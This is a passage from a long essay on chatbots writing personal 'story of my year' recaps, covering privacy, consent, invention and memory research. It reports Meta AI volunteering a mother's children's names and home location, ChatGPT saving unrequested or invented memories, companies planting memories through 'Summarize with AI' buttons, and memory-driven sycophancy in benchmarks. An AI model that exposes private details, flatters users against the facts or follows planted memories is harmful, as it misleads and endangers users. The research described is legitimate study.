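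Other people may also see the account. Suppose Helen opens a recap to show her rowing club how many questions she asked about blisters, and the next screen mentions propranolol. The Register (2014) reported that people who posted their Year in Review albums without checking the pictures found out too late that they had shared painful moments. For some people, safety depends on who sees what they share. One woman in the Facebook study sent old family pictures only by private message, because acquaintances had forwarded her public posts to an abusive ex-husband against whom she had a restraining order.

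A judgment about someone's character can hurt even if no one else sees it. If Helen has asked a chatbot thirty times whether a message sounds rude, a recap might tell her, "You need approval before you speak." Her chats support that, and her friends might even agree. But she wanted help with wording, and the chatbot never sees the messages she sends without a second thought, so a summary that fits her chats may still be unfair to her. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026) reports a related concern about *MeBo*, a voice companion designed to help older people revisit memories. Participants described sharing memories as a vulnerable act, which made judgment, misplaced enthusiasm and excessive probing matter more.

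Finally, a chatbot can raise a painful subject that the user didn't ask about. Helen asks for a training plan, and the chatbot begins its reply by noting that exercise helps many people after a divorce.

### Meta AI and the Robins family

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, describes a mother in Utah, Kalie Robins, who feared for her children. Robins posted a video of herself and one of her two young daughters singing in the car. The girl's face was visible, but Robins didn't name her. When the video also appeared on Facebook, Meta's AI suggested a question that no one had asked: "Who's the child passenger?"

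Robins tapped the question, and the reply named both daughters. It seemed to draw on years of posts, many of them by grandparents and other relatives. More suggested questions followed, including one about the girls' ages, which produced a timeline based on birthday posts and birth announcements. Another was "Where does Kalie Robins live?", according to Tech Times UK's *Are You F***ing Kidding Me?* (2026). Robins said the answer combined old posts about former homes with newer information, and that the AI also produced a photograph she believed she had deleted years earlier.

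Robins objected to what the AI had put together, though she didn't claim that it had the facts wrong. She accepted that she had chosen to post her children online, but said she hadn't known that AI could assemble the pieces in this way. Meta said it had designed the feature to tell people more about posts, using information they could already access. It also acknowledged that Robins should not have received the prompts and said it had fixed the problem. Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom's approach to online privacy* (2026) quotes the company as saying it "missed the mark".

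Much of the detail comes from Robins, though she shared screenshots and Meta doesn't dispute that the prompts appeared. The reports don't establish whether a stranger would have received the same answers. If Meta is right about access, the AI may have told Robins only what she could have found by searching. That would answer a complaint about secrecy, but Meta's software still brought up her children's identities and her home under a video of a song.

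### When distress is not harm

The obvious objection is that people can be upset by something and still be glad they saw it. Jeremy, a stay-at-home father in the Facebook study, was struggling with his son when Facebook showed him a photograph of his father, who had died 18 years earlier. He cried as he went to sleep that night, but he also found the experience beautiful and felt as if his father were telling him to keep going. Of the 20 people interviewed, 14 described their reaction as both good and bad, five as good, and one as bad.

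Lustig and colleagues began by looking for harm and were first inclined to detect sensitive content and remove it, but the interviews changed their minds. However, their sample was small and included only people who had used the feature within the past day, so it left out anyone who was staying off Facebook to avoid such reminders. Some interviewees knew people who did this for weeks at a time, or who had deleted their accounts and started new ones. One of the researchers also worked for Meta.

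Defenders of the fitness check can accept Jeremy's case, because calling a text emotionally unsafe gives a reason for care but doesn't prove harm. Jeremy also worked out the photograph's meaning himself. The same thought might have seemed presumptuous if a chatbot had written, "Your father is telling you not to give up." Meyer, by contrast, had already decided not to look back, and the advertisement kept making him do so.

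### Hard truths

One reader commented under Meyer's essay that Year in Review was at worst "a mirror" that couldn't show him anything he didn't already know. Others replied that Facebook had chosen the photograph and the party frame, and that Meyer had spent the year writing openly about his loss.

A chatbot is even less like a mirror, because it adds interpretations. But this strengthens the case for hard truths, since people can learn something new from an interpretation. Suppose Helen asks why she and Paul keep quarrelling, and her chats show that she often cancels on him at the last minute. A soothing answer that left this out would be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

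The best reply is to distinguish answering a question from volunteering information. Google takes this approach to health, where Gemini aims not to make assumptions unprompted but will discuss the subject if the user asks. When Helen asks about Paul, she invites an honest answer, but when she asks for "the story of my year", she isn't clearly inviting a verdict on her character. However, a friend who noticed that Helen was drinking more might be right to mention it unasked, and silence could be dangerous in the cases of delusion and crisis described later.

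### Grief and paternalism

A system that avoids every painful subject can hurt people too. Another of Meyer's readers had lost their mother in February, but their Year in Review began in April or May and they couldn't add the earlier months. They felt that Facebook was "erasing" their loss. *Afterglow* (2026), a design study about mourning pets, explains that other people often minimise the loss of a pet, so mourners need recognition that the relationship was real. Many also keep a bond with the dead through stories, objects and rituals, and don't aim to let go.

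But constant reminders are no better. *Afterglow* also cites interviews with members of online pet-loss groups, which found that taking part could keep members grieving, an effect the researchers called "compulsory grief". In the model of bereavement they used, mourners alternate between facing the loss and rebuilding their lives, with periods of respite. A fixed rule about showing or hiding reminders of the dead cannot adapt to these shifts.

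A company also can't simply sort subjects into safe and unsafe. The people in the Facebook study generally didn't want to see former partners or estranged relatives, while none mentioned deleting posts about someone who had died. But some kept pictures of an ex to show their children one day.

The charge of paternalism is strongest here. A company is paternalistic when it decides, for its users' own good, which parts of their lives they may see. Facebook's filter for negative memories could be called paternalistic. Meyer's proposal mostly avoids that criticism because he wanted the company to ask users.

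Asking once may not be enough, though. OpenAI made its 2025 recap optional, which largely meets Meyer's demand. But someone who agrees to a recap hasn't agreed to every subject in it, and the company's FAQ describes no way to leave out a person or a month except by deleting memories or chats. Asking about each subject has a drawback too, because "Shall I include your divorce?" already brings up the divorce. An open question, such as whether there is anything to leave out, lets Helen decide whether to mention the divorce.

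### What a test of fitness would need to know

The interviews and cases suggest what a system would have to find out before judging whether a true account was suitable for Helen to read.

| What the test needs to know | How a chatbot could find out |
|---|---|
| Whether she wants this subject | From her request, or by asking |
| When and where she is reading | From the clock, and from her location if she shares it |
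| Who else will see or hear it | By asking |
| How she is feeling | By asking, or by guessing from her messages |
| What the event means to her now | From what she says about it |
| What else reminds her of it | Often not at all |

The last row may be the hardest. One woman in the Facebook study associated her late grandfather with skiing and honeybees, so even an advertisement for honey could remind her of him. Lustig and colleagues point out that no sensor measures a person's state of mind. Inferring it from other signals could invade privacy, and asking about it constantly would be tiresome. Tests described later examine whether stored memories help a model judge emotions.

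A test that tried to predict Helen's reaction would therefore often fail. A more practical test would check the request and the draft reply to see whether she had asked for the subject, whether the wording assumed a mood or judged her, and whether she could stop reading before the painful part. Lustig and colleagues compare this kind of control to that of a photo album, which people choose to take off the shelf and can skip through. *Reconstruction and Reflection of Positive Experiences through Resurfacing Laughter-indexed Everyday Moments* (2026) recommends similar control even for happy memories. Its design guidelines call for prompts that are optional, easy to dismiss and sensitive to what the user is doing.

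A chatbot can ask Helen who will read her story and whether to leave anything out. But if she names the divorce, the chatbot can respect her wish next December only if it keeps a record of that wish. The list of memories it keeps about her would then include a note that the divorce is a painful subject.

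## The view that invention is acceptable when the user wants it

Helen might also tell the chatbot that it needn't stick to the facts, and ask for a story in which she rows for Britain, a poem about the night buses, or a roast (a set of rude jokes about her). Some people enjoy this even when it stings. ChatGPT's 2025 recap labelled one journalist "the Navigator" and wrote a poem about their habit of testing new AI features early. The resulting TechRadar article, *ChatGPT's attempt at Spotify Wrapped is more embarrassing than any song list*, complains cheerfully about the poem but calls the recap's pictures clever.

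On a third view, a chatbot may invent things about a user who wants it to, as long as it makes clear that it is inventing and leaves the user in control.

### The case for permission

Writing fiction isn't lying. Philip Sidney argued in the sixteenth century that poets never lie because they affirm nothing, and a chatbot that writes a pirate story at Helen's request affirms nothing about her either. Because it is her own life, Helen could also write a novel about her divorce without asking anyone, and a company would need a good reason to refuse to help her.

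A ban on going beyond what users have said would also end most personalisation. If Helen asks what to buy Paul for his birthday, a chatbot that knows only that he lives in Leeds has to guess. If she asks for a travel plan, it has to guess how far she likes to walk and what she can afford.

Some guesses are much easier to justify than others. Let p be the probability that a guess is right, b the benefit if it is right and c the cost if it is wrong. The guess is worth making when pb > (1 − p)c, which is the same as

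p > c / (b + c)

If a good gift idea helps Helen four times as much as a bad one hurts her, the chatbot should offer any idea with more than a 20% chance of being right. But if wrongly telling her that she has anxiety would hurt her nine times as much as a correct guess would help, the chatbot needs to be more than 90% sure before saying it. If even a correct guess would hurt her, the chatbot shouldn't say it, however confident it is.

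A chatbot can also act on a guess without stating it, for example by suggesting a cheap hotel without telling Helen that she seems short of money. This is more tactful, but it hides an inference that the view requires chatbots to make visible. One compromise is for the chatbot to use the guess quietly and explain it if she asks.

People who demand evidence for factual claims can accept the pirate story and the gift idea. People disagree about realistic stories that mix Helen's real year with invented scenes. Someone who would permit these stories may think that Helen can choose a version that doesn't mark the invented parts, as long as she knows it contains them.

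### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, on 29 October 2026. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). An earlier edition told models to avoid gratuitous abuse unless the user explicitly asks for it (OpenAI, 2025). In its example, a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast. Jokes about his height and hairline follow the rule, and a refusal breaks it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the October 2026 text similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice (2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*), so models can probably still roast users who ask for it.

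The revision added a section on memories and other context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article, quotes the section's main warning, that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. When something is unclear or sensitive, it should ask or state its assumption. If users ask how it used their context, it should answer fully and accurately, which is close to the compromise over the cheap hotel.

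The same section covers sensitive facts that reach the wrong audience. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The pregnancy example seems open to that criticism. In a harder example, a user who has told the chatbot about a miscarriage would ask it for a funny poem about her year.

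Anthropic permits something similar for different reasons. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should think and behave. In the version published in January 2026, honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, meaning first-person claims that something is true. They don't apply to performative assertions, which both sides understand are not the speaker's own claims, so role-play at the user's request is not a lie. The constitution also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and treats privacy as one value to weigh among others.

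Anthropic's distinction explains why the pirate story is acceptable, but it applies only when both sides understand that a claim is performative. The June phone call doesn't meet that condition because Helen hadn't agreed to any fiction. For sensitive traits, Google's rule that Gemini should not make unprompted assumptions about health is more specific than a general instruction to weigh privacy.

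None of these documents guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, also found significant gaps.

### Possible benefits

The best evidence that changing a painful story can help comes from imagery rescripting, a psychological treatment in which the patient pictures a bad memory and then imagines it going differently. Someone bullied at school might imagine entering the scene as an adult and sending the bullies away. *Imagery rescripting as a clinical intervention for aversive memories* (Morina, Lancee and Arntz, 2017) pooled 19 trials with 363 patients and found large improvements, although only seven of the trials were randomised.

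In this treatment the patient knows the new version is imaginary and works on it with a therapist. Helen's chatbot chose the scene in the car park by itself and presented it as something that had happened. The trials therefore support helping people imagine a different ending, but provide little evidence about inventing one for them.

Reminiscence therapy, in which people with dementia talk about their past, often using photographs or music, has weaker evidence. *Reminiscence therapy for dementia* (Woods et al., 2018) reviewed 22 studies and found that the benefits were often small and varied between settings. The therapy also uses real memories, so a chatbot that filled the gaps with plausible scenes would be adding something the studies didn't test, for people who may be unable to correct it.

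The TimeSlips programme comes closer to permitted invention. Groups of people with dementia look at an unusual picture and make up a story about it, with no pressure to remember anything. Fritsch and colleagues (2009), in *Impact of TimeSlips*, studied 20 nursing homes, half of which ran the programme, and found that residents in those homes were more engaged and alert. But the residents were inventing stories about strangers, so the finding doesn't show that invented stories about their own lives would be good for them. None of this research involved a chatbot.

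### A story whose frame the user forgets

Suppose Helen asks for "a short story based on my year, with some drama". The chatbot includes an invented phone call in June, and she saves the text knowing that it is fiction. Two years later she finds it in a folder called "My year" and no longer remembers what she asked for. Because the divorce and the rowing club in the story are real, she may believe the phone call was real too.

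Helen did give permission, but two years later she may not remember which details were invented. A notice at the top of the chat won't help if she copied only the story. The memory experiments described later address whether people come to believe such details. The risk is greatest for realistic scenes, because nobody would mistake a scene in which Helen captures a Spanish galleon for a real event.

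The text itself can therefore show that it is fiction. If the chatbot writes in the third person about a dispatcher called Ellen and her brother Tom, the text will still look like a story when Helen finds it, and she loses very little by the change. If she insists on her own name, the chatbot can add a title such as "An invented year", which would at least stay with the text if she copies all of it.

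The chatbot, too, can later treat an invented scene as fact, or keep inventing when the user wants facts. KIberblick reports that under the new Spec a model should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference. That rule should stop the chatbot from adding drama to next year's factual summary because Helen once asked for some. Separating stated facts from inferred ones helps less here, because a scene invented on request is neither. The memory system has to store the scene as fiction or leave it out.

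### A request that could mean either

When Helen says "Tell me the story of my year," it's unclear whether she wants any invention. An example in the new Spec suggests what to do. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the August and October editions, OpenAI counts both ordering the cake immediately and refusing outright as violations. In the approved reply, the model asks whether this is a deliberate exception or the user would like to wait before deciding.

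Helen's chatbot could ask something just as short: "Only what you've told me, or shall I make some of it up?" Too many questions would be annoying, and the 2025 edition of the Spec discouraged trivial ones. When a request is unclear, it allowed a model to make a safe guess and state its assumptions. The safe guess here is a factual account, because Helen can ask for embellishment in her next message but can't undo having read an invented scene as fact.

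A defender of permission should accept this default, because the argument depends on the user wanting invention. A guess that Helen would probably enjoy a touching scene is not a request for one. In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Helen's request depends on such a premise, because it assumes that the chatbot knows enough about her year.

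### A relative who never agreed

Helen can agree to a story about herself, but Paul is in it too, and nobody has asked him. Still, people have long written about their relatives in diaries, letters and novels. If everyone named had to consent, Helen couldn't get help with a birthday poem for her brother.

OpenAI has usually trusted the user on this. Under the 2025 edition, a model should assume that users have the right to share the material they provide. In one example, it turns an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. But that rule covers rearranging information the user already has, and a chatbot that invents a drive from Leeds is making a new claim about Paul. The October 2026 edition calls for more care because, according to 日本時事新聞, it extends the model's concern to people who appear in the work as well as the user.

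European law makes a similar distinction between Helen and the company. The GDPR doesn't apply to a private person's purely personal or household activities, so she can keep a story about Paul on her phone. The exemption doesn't cover a company that processes personal data to provide the service.

The invention's content also matters. A story in which Paul drives through the night to help is flattering, and he might laugh about it. If the chatbot writes instead that he let the phone ring because he was tired of her problems, Helen may feel a little colder towards him at Christmas, even though she asked for fiction. She accepted that risk for herself, but Paul didn't. A sensible limit would be for the chatbot to include relatives in private stories when users ask, but not to attach plausible misconduct, illness or betrayal to a real name unless the user supplied that detail. If the user wants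 a villain, the chatbot can use an invented name.

### Consent to something nobody has seen

A user agrees to a generated text before it exists. That consent can still have value, because patients also agree to operations without knowing exactly how they will go. But patients need to know what kind of thing will happen and what the main risks are, and they need to be able to change their minds.

The professor in OpenAI's example knew roughly what to expect because he chose the targets himself by mentioning his height and hair. But if Helen types "Roast me" to a chatbot with memory, it can choose from everything it has stored, including her divorce and her prescription. She has agreed to rude jokes, but probably not to jokes about anything it remembers. The chatbot should therefore take its targets from her request or ask her for some. A poem about her year needs more material, but she should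 still know whether the chatbot will draw on stored memories.

OpenAI's new text accounts for requests that people may regret. A passage quoted by Mowshowitz says a model should consider how the user might respond to consequences they have overlooked, and can raise them with the user. It should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has made. So if someone asks for a letter in the voice of their dead mother, the chatbot can mention that the letter may be upsetting and offer to start with a few lines. It shouldn't refuse because it expects regret, or take a request for comfort as permission to invent a deathbed apology.

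Consent also includes being able to stop. Helen should be able to delete the story and any memory the system made from it. Deleting the story can't undo the effect of reading it, so the limits have to be in place before the system writes it.

### An experiment that would help to settle the dispute

The case for allowing invention depends on whether users can tell invented details about themselves from recorded ones. Researchers could test this with volunteers who have used a chatbot with memory for at least a year. The chatbot would write an account of each volunteer that mixes recorded and invented details. Some volunteers would get no warning, some a notice at the top, and some a mark on each invented sentence. They would then say which details came from the record, immediately and again a month later without the marks.

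A standard measure of how well people separate two kinds of item is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of recorded details that volunteers correctly call recorded, F is the share of invented details that they wrongly call recorded, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. If H is 90% and F is 10%, d′ is about 2.6. If F rises to 60%, d′ falls to about 1.0. A d′ of zero means volunteers can't tell recorded details from invented ones. The researchers would also have to ask which invented details happened to be true, because Helen might recognise a real event that she never mentioned to the chatbot.

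If volunteers still did well after a month, even with only a notice at the top, users could safely choose realistic fiction about themselves. If they did well only when each invented sentence was marked, stories without those marks would be hard to defend. The researchers should also report results for events, such as the phone call, separately from results for motives, such as Helen's supposed reason for rowing.

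## The view that assistants should remember less about their users

Helen told her chatbot about her propranolol so that it would remind her about refills. In December, it wrote a story about her year that mentioned the drug and added a diagnosis. Someone who demands evidence would object to the diagnosis, and someone who shares Meyer's concerns would object to the story discussing her health at all. On a fourth view, the mistake came earlier, when the system stored the drug as a general fact about Helen and then gave it to the model for a request that had nothing to do with refills.

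People who take this view want chatbots to store less and to use each memory only for the kind of request the user had in mind. One basis for the idea is contextual integrity, the philosopher Nissenbaum's theory that information should move only in ways that suit the setting where a person shared it. A patient who tells her doctor which drug she takes expects the pharmacist to find out, but not her employer. The GDPR similarly requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes, limit the data to what those purposes require, and not reuse it in ways that conflict with them. These rules may not restrain a chatbot much, because a company can name "personalisation" as the purpose, and almost any fact about a user could serve it.

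The theory also doesn't fully fit Helen's case, because it mainly concerns who learns something, and the chatbot told Helen only what she had told it, plus a guess. So the view needs a second claim, that a memory can make an answer worse even when nobody else sees it. Several research groups have now tested that claim.

### What ChatGPT had saved

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined real memories. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, nearly all in the United States and Europe, donated copies of their histories. These contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the users, or about 32 each. ChatGPT wrote these memories during conversations, so the study covers the older kind of memory, not the summary that OpenAI's background process now maintains.

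The researchers searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "store" and "save". They found a request in 84 cases, or 4%, and describe the other 96% as the system's own decision. The search could miss requests worded differently, such as "keep in mind that I don't eat meat", but it would have to miss hundreds of them to change the conclusion. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) reports that OpenAI's documentation on memory uses the phrase "You're in control" five times.

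People other than the user can also add to a chatbot's memory. CJR reports that Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies trying to plant memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons, which included instructions to remember the company as a trusted source. In July 2025, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology also found that chatbots could bring back memories a user had deleted.

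Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the entries. They found personal data in 28% of them, but the GDPR defines personal data so broadly that a name qualifies. Data in the law's special categories, such as health and religion, appeared in 7%. CJR describes all 28% as sensitive, which overstates the finding. Even so, about a third of the participants had health information in their memories, despite OpenAI's policy against saving it unless the user asks. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o's privacy labels only 74% of the time, so these figures are estimates.

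GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of the entries. Some of these are intimate, such as a note that a user fears failure when making career decisions, or feels lonely despite having friends and family. But most record a desire, and the researchers define desires to include ordinary preferences, so a note that Helen likes window seats would count.

### How faithful the memories were

GPT-4o then rated how well each user's record supported each memory. The examples below come from Dash and colleagues.

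| Rating | Share of memories | What the user asked for | What ChatGPT saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | Help with questions to ask at a job interview | The user is preparing for a job interview |
| Inferred | 14% | Cheap meals that give more energy | The user wants to improve his energy by adjusting his diet |
| Weakly supported | 5% | Bands like Nirvana | The user likes Nirvana |
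| Unsupported | 4% | A cover letter, with a file attached | The user's name |

If the weakly supported and unsupported entries were spread evenly, each person would have about three. Some of those entries are true. The name in the last row, for example, was probably in the attached file, which GPT-4o didn't see.

The ratings can also be too generous. GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's earlier memories as well as the current conversation, so an error that ChatGPT had saved once could count as support for saving it again. The paper's headline figure, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote, is even weaker evidence because it measures how many of an entry's words appear in the user's messages. The entry "took up rowing after her divorce" would score well because Helen's messages contain nearly all of those words, even though she joined the club two months before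 the divorce became final.

One weakly supported memory shows how fiction can enter a chatbot's memory. A user asked ChatGPT to give someone a more interesting occupation, ruling out travel writer, photographer and anything to do with virtual reality. ChatGPT saved a memory that this person's occupation had changed to creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. Dash and colleagues don't identify the person, but a request to ChatGPT can't change a real person's job, so this was almost certainly a character in something the user was writing. The fashion job isn't in the user's message, so ChatGPT probably invented it. Nothing in the entry marks it as fiction. If the user had been Helen and the character had shared her brother Paul's name, a later story about her year could have said that her brother worked in fashion.

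A memory can be faithful to what a user said and still not be worth keeping. GPT-4o gave its top rating to a memory that a user had reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House "in their model", which would probably improve few later conversations. ChatGPT already leaves out most of what people write, though. Even in the conversations where it saved something, only about one message in eleven led to a memory.

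### Memories in the wrong answer

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do with a store like this by giving 18 of them short lists of memories about invented users, followed by a question. In 200 cases, the memories a model might wrongly use came from another part of the user's life and were irrelevant to the question. In another 200, they recorded a belief or trait that should not have affected the answer. The last 100 cases were a control, in which a good answer required the memories.

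Another model judged the replies. The median failure rate was 53% when the memories were irrelevant and 97% when they recorded a belief or trait. With irrelevant memories, the rate ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3.

These rates are high partly because of how the test was designed. Each model answered the 400 questions three times and failed a question if any of the three replies was bad. If only one reply per question is counted, the medians drop to about 28% and 87%. The researchers also used a search procedure to find cases that made models fail, and kept those that caused failures in several models. The results therefore show how models handle difficult cases, but are little help in estimating how often an ordinary user would see a failure.

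The most useful result for this dispute comes from a control experiment in which the researchers kept the questions but replaced the memories with ones from other, randomly chosen cases. The failure rate on the belief questions fell from between 59% and 100%, depending on the model, to between 6% and 42%. The models still had a list of personal facts, but those facts were less easy to connect to the question. The number of memories seems to matter less than whether one of them suggests an easy but wrong connection, as the divorce and the rowing club did.

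In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) looked at why irrelevant memories reach the answer. They wrote 1,700 questions for 20 users from the LoCoMo conversations and tested six models with each of four memory systems and with no memory. Memory lowered the scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Part of that drop comes from the test's design, because a model without memories can't bring them into an answer, and about half the questions measure whether a model keeps repeating itself.

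Their analysis of the causes found that the memory systems returned entries even when none of them related to the question. The models then weighed each piece of remembered text more than twice as heavily as each piece of the question, as measured by attention. People are much better at judging whether a remembered preference applies. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports a gap in accuracy of 40% to 90% between people and leading models on this task.

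### Memories that make a model agree

A chatbot that agrees too readily could turn a user's passing low opinion of herself into part of her life story. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested agreement with real users in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. At MIT and Penn State, they had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had decided the writer was in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile made from those conversations.

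Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, made a similar comparison using questions with right answers. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science or medicine, or a norm that would excuse an immoral act. They then put a related question to the model, either after the full conversation or with only the memories that one of three commercial systems had extracted from it. Their measure is

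S = P(y = y* | y₀ = ŷ)

where y₀ is the model's answer with no context, ŷ is the right answer, y is its answer with context and y* is the wrong answer that the user favoured. S is thus the share of initially right answers that the model gave up for the user's wrong one.

The table shows how far each kind of context raised sycophancy, in percentage points above the rate with no context.

| Study | Model | Full conversations | Extracted memories |
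|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 45 |
| Jain and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 33 |
| Jain and colleagues | GPT 4.1 Mini | 4 | 16 |
| Jain and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 25 | No significant change |
| Jain and colleagues | GPT 5.1 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Bensal and colleagues, moral questions | GPT-5.2 | 5 | 17 to 40 |

The effect was much smaller on science questions, where GPT-5.2 gave up 1.1% of its right answers after a full conversation and at most 3.7% with extracted memories.

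For most of these models, a short list of memories did more damage than the conversation it came from. Bensal and colleagues think this happens because extraction keeps the user's claim and drops the assistant's objection. Suppose Helen tells a chatbot she is bad at keeping friends, and it points out that she has just described three of them. The store may keep only "Helen is bad at keeping friends", and next December's story could present that as fact. When the invented users took back their mistakes, the effect almost disappeared. With Mem0, the worst of the three systems, the rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

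Jain and colleagues suggest that another cause was their prompt for the memory profiles, because it told the models to personalise their answers. That instruction may have had a larger effect than the profiles themselves. Bensal and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt and the content of the memories separately and found that both raised sycophancy, but the content raised it more.

Memory can also make a chatbot more likely to agree that something happened when it didn't. In one part of their test, Hu and colleagues asked models about plausible events that had never happened to the user, and scored how well they resisted confirming them. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 out of 100 without memory and between 22 and 27 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26 without memory and between 14 and 17 with it. If Helen wrongly remembered that Paul had come to her regatta and asked the chatbot about it,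 its memories of Paul and the rowing club might make it more likely to agree.

### Facts and feelings

User history can also make answers less accurate when the question has nothing to do with the user. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) attributes an error to personalisation when a model answers correctly without the user's history but wrongly with it. The paper's test has 1,000 questions, half about the user and half about facts that are the same for everyone. Three fairly small models became less accurate on the factual half as they received more of a user's history.

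They also studied whether such errors would spread to people who learn from these models, using a simulation with small language models as the pupils. Pupils taught by a personalised model gave fewer right answers than those taught by an ordinary one, with an average drop of 10.5%. A person might doubt a strange answer or look it up, so the experiment is weak evidence about human learning.

Emotional judgment matters more for Helen, because checking whether a story is fit for her to read depends on it. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to say what he is most likely to feel. The correct answer is joy. The researchers repeated the test with a profile of the user in the model's instructions. They wrote a privileged and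 a disadvantaged version of each profile, and removed questions whose answers might reasonably depend on a person's background.

Eleven models' scores changed significantly, nearly all for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.9% correct to 80.1% with privileged profiles and 77.4% with disadvantaged ones. Some other changes were tiny, and one model improved.

This shows that a profile can distract a model from a question about somebody else. The user in this test was never the person in the question, so it doesn't show whether knowing about Helen makes a model worse at judging Helen's feelings. In a second, more relevant test, the user asked for advice about their own feelings. The quality of the advice from the three models tested varied with the user's age and gender. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT 5.1's steadiness in the study by Jain and colleagues suggests that some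 of these faults can be reduced.

### When remembering less causes errors

A model without facts may guess, as Helen's chatbot did about June, and later evidence shows how much models invent when they have little information. Lacking some facts is also dangerous. For example, a chatbot that has forgotten a user's asthma may recommend ibuprofen.

Pulipaka and colleagues measured part of this drawback. They gave the models a memory only if it was similar enough in meaning to the question, and gradually raised the threshold. At the strictest setting, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0%, and failures from users' beliefs and traits fell from 88% to 14%. But the models failed 97% of the questions that needed memories, up from 20%. When a second model chose the memories instead, failures from irrelevant memories fell to 31% and failures on questions that needed memories rose only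 from 19% to 27%, but agreement with users' beliefs hardly changed.

Good memories can also correct a model's errors. Bensal and colleagues tested a condition in which the user was right. When a model had first answered a moral question wrongly, extracted memories led it to the correct answer in at least 72% of cases. Deference to the user can therefore spread the user's knowledge as well as their mistakes.

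Their results also count against simply keeping less. Mem0 supplied the least text of the three systems, about 47 tokens per moral question, and produced the most sycophancy, while Zep supplied the most memories and produced the least. When the researchers replaced Mem0's snippets with short summaries that kept both sides of the conversation, the rate of sycophancy fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. They warn that these summaries could not be updated and would probably get worse as a history grew. Still, the memory "takes propranolol, wants refill reminders" left room for a false diagnosis because it omitted the reason for the drug, and recording "takes propranolol for migraine" would have prevented that.

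"Remember less" can mean covering fewer parts of a person's life or keeping fewer words about each. The evidence gives some support to covering fewer parts and counts against keeping fewer words. It gives the most support to a third policy, which is to keep memories but use them only when they are relevant. Models already differ in this skill. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2% of the *PersistBench* questions that needed memories and 18% of those where the memories were irrelevant. GPT-4o failed 53% of the first kind and 13% of the second.

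Sun and colleagues got a similar result by adjusting a model's internal signals whenever the user's history seemed to be interfering. In one set-up, a Llama model's accuracy on factual questions rose from 17.2% to 75.2%, while its accuracy on personal questions fell only from 47.2% to 46.4%. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside developers don't have for ChatGPT. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a newer test, measures whether a system correctly ignores, limits, updates or uses each memory.

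Selective use doesn't address every worry behind this view. Even if a company rarely mentions Helen's prescription, someone could steal the stored record, demand it in court or use it to choose advertisements, and only storing less will help with those risks.

### A comparison that would settle the question

None of these experiments asked a model to write about the user's own life. They mostly used questions that a model could answer better by ignoring what it knew about the person, but a model needs that knowledge to write "the story of my year". To find out whether removing memories would reduce the harm from such stories, researchers would need volunteers who have used one chatbot for a long time and can check what it writes about them.

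Each volunteer's requests would go to the same model four times: with no memories, with the memories it uses now, with only the memories on the subject of the request, and with the original passages behind those memories. The instructions would otherwise be identical, to avoid the prompt problem that Jain and colleagues noticed. The requests should come from the volunteers' ordinary use, with the story added, because cases chosen for their difficulty can't show how common a failure is. The volunteers wouldn't know which version they were reading, and would mark every claim that was false or unwelcome and every place where the model lacked a fact it needed.

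Removing memory would reduce harm overall if

a(W₁ − W₀) > b(M₀ − M₁)

Here W is the average number of false or unwelcome claims per request, and M is the average number of missing facts. The subscript 1 means with memory and 0 means without. The weights a and b are how much harm each kind of error does. For example, the strict filter in *PersistBench* cut irrelevant uses of memory by 50 percentage points but raised missed memories by 77 points. Leaving sycophancy aside, if the two kinds of question were equally common, the filter would be worthwhile only if using an irrelevant memory did more than about one and a half times as much harm as missing a relevant one.

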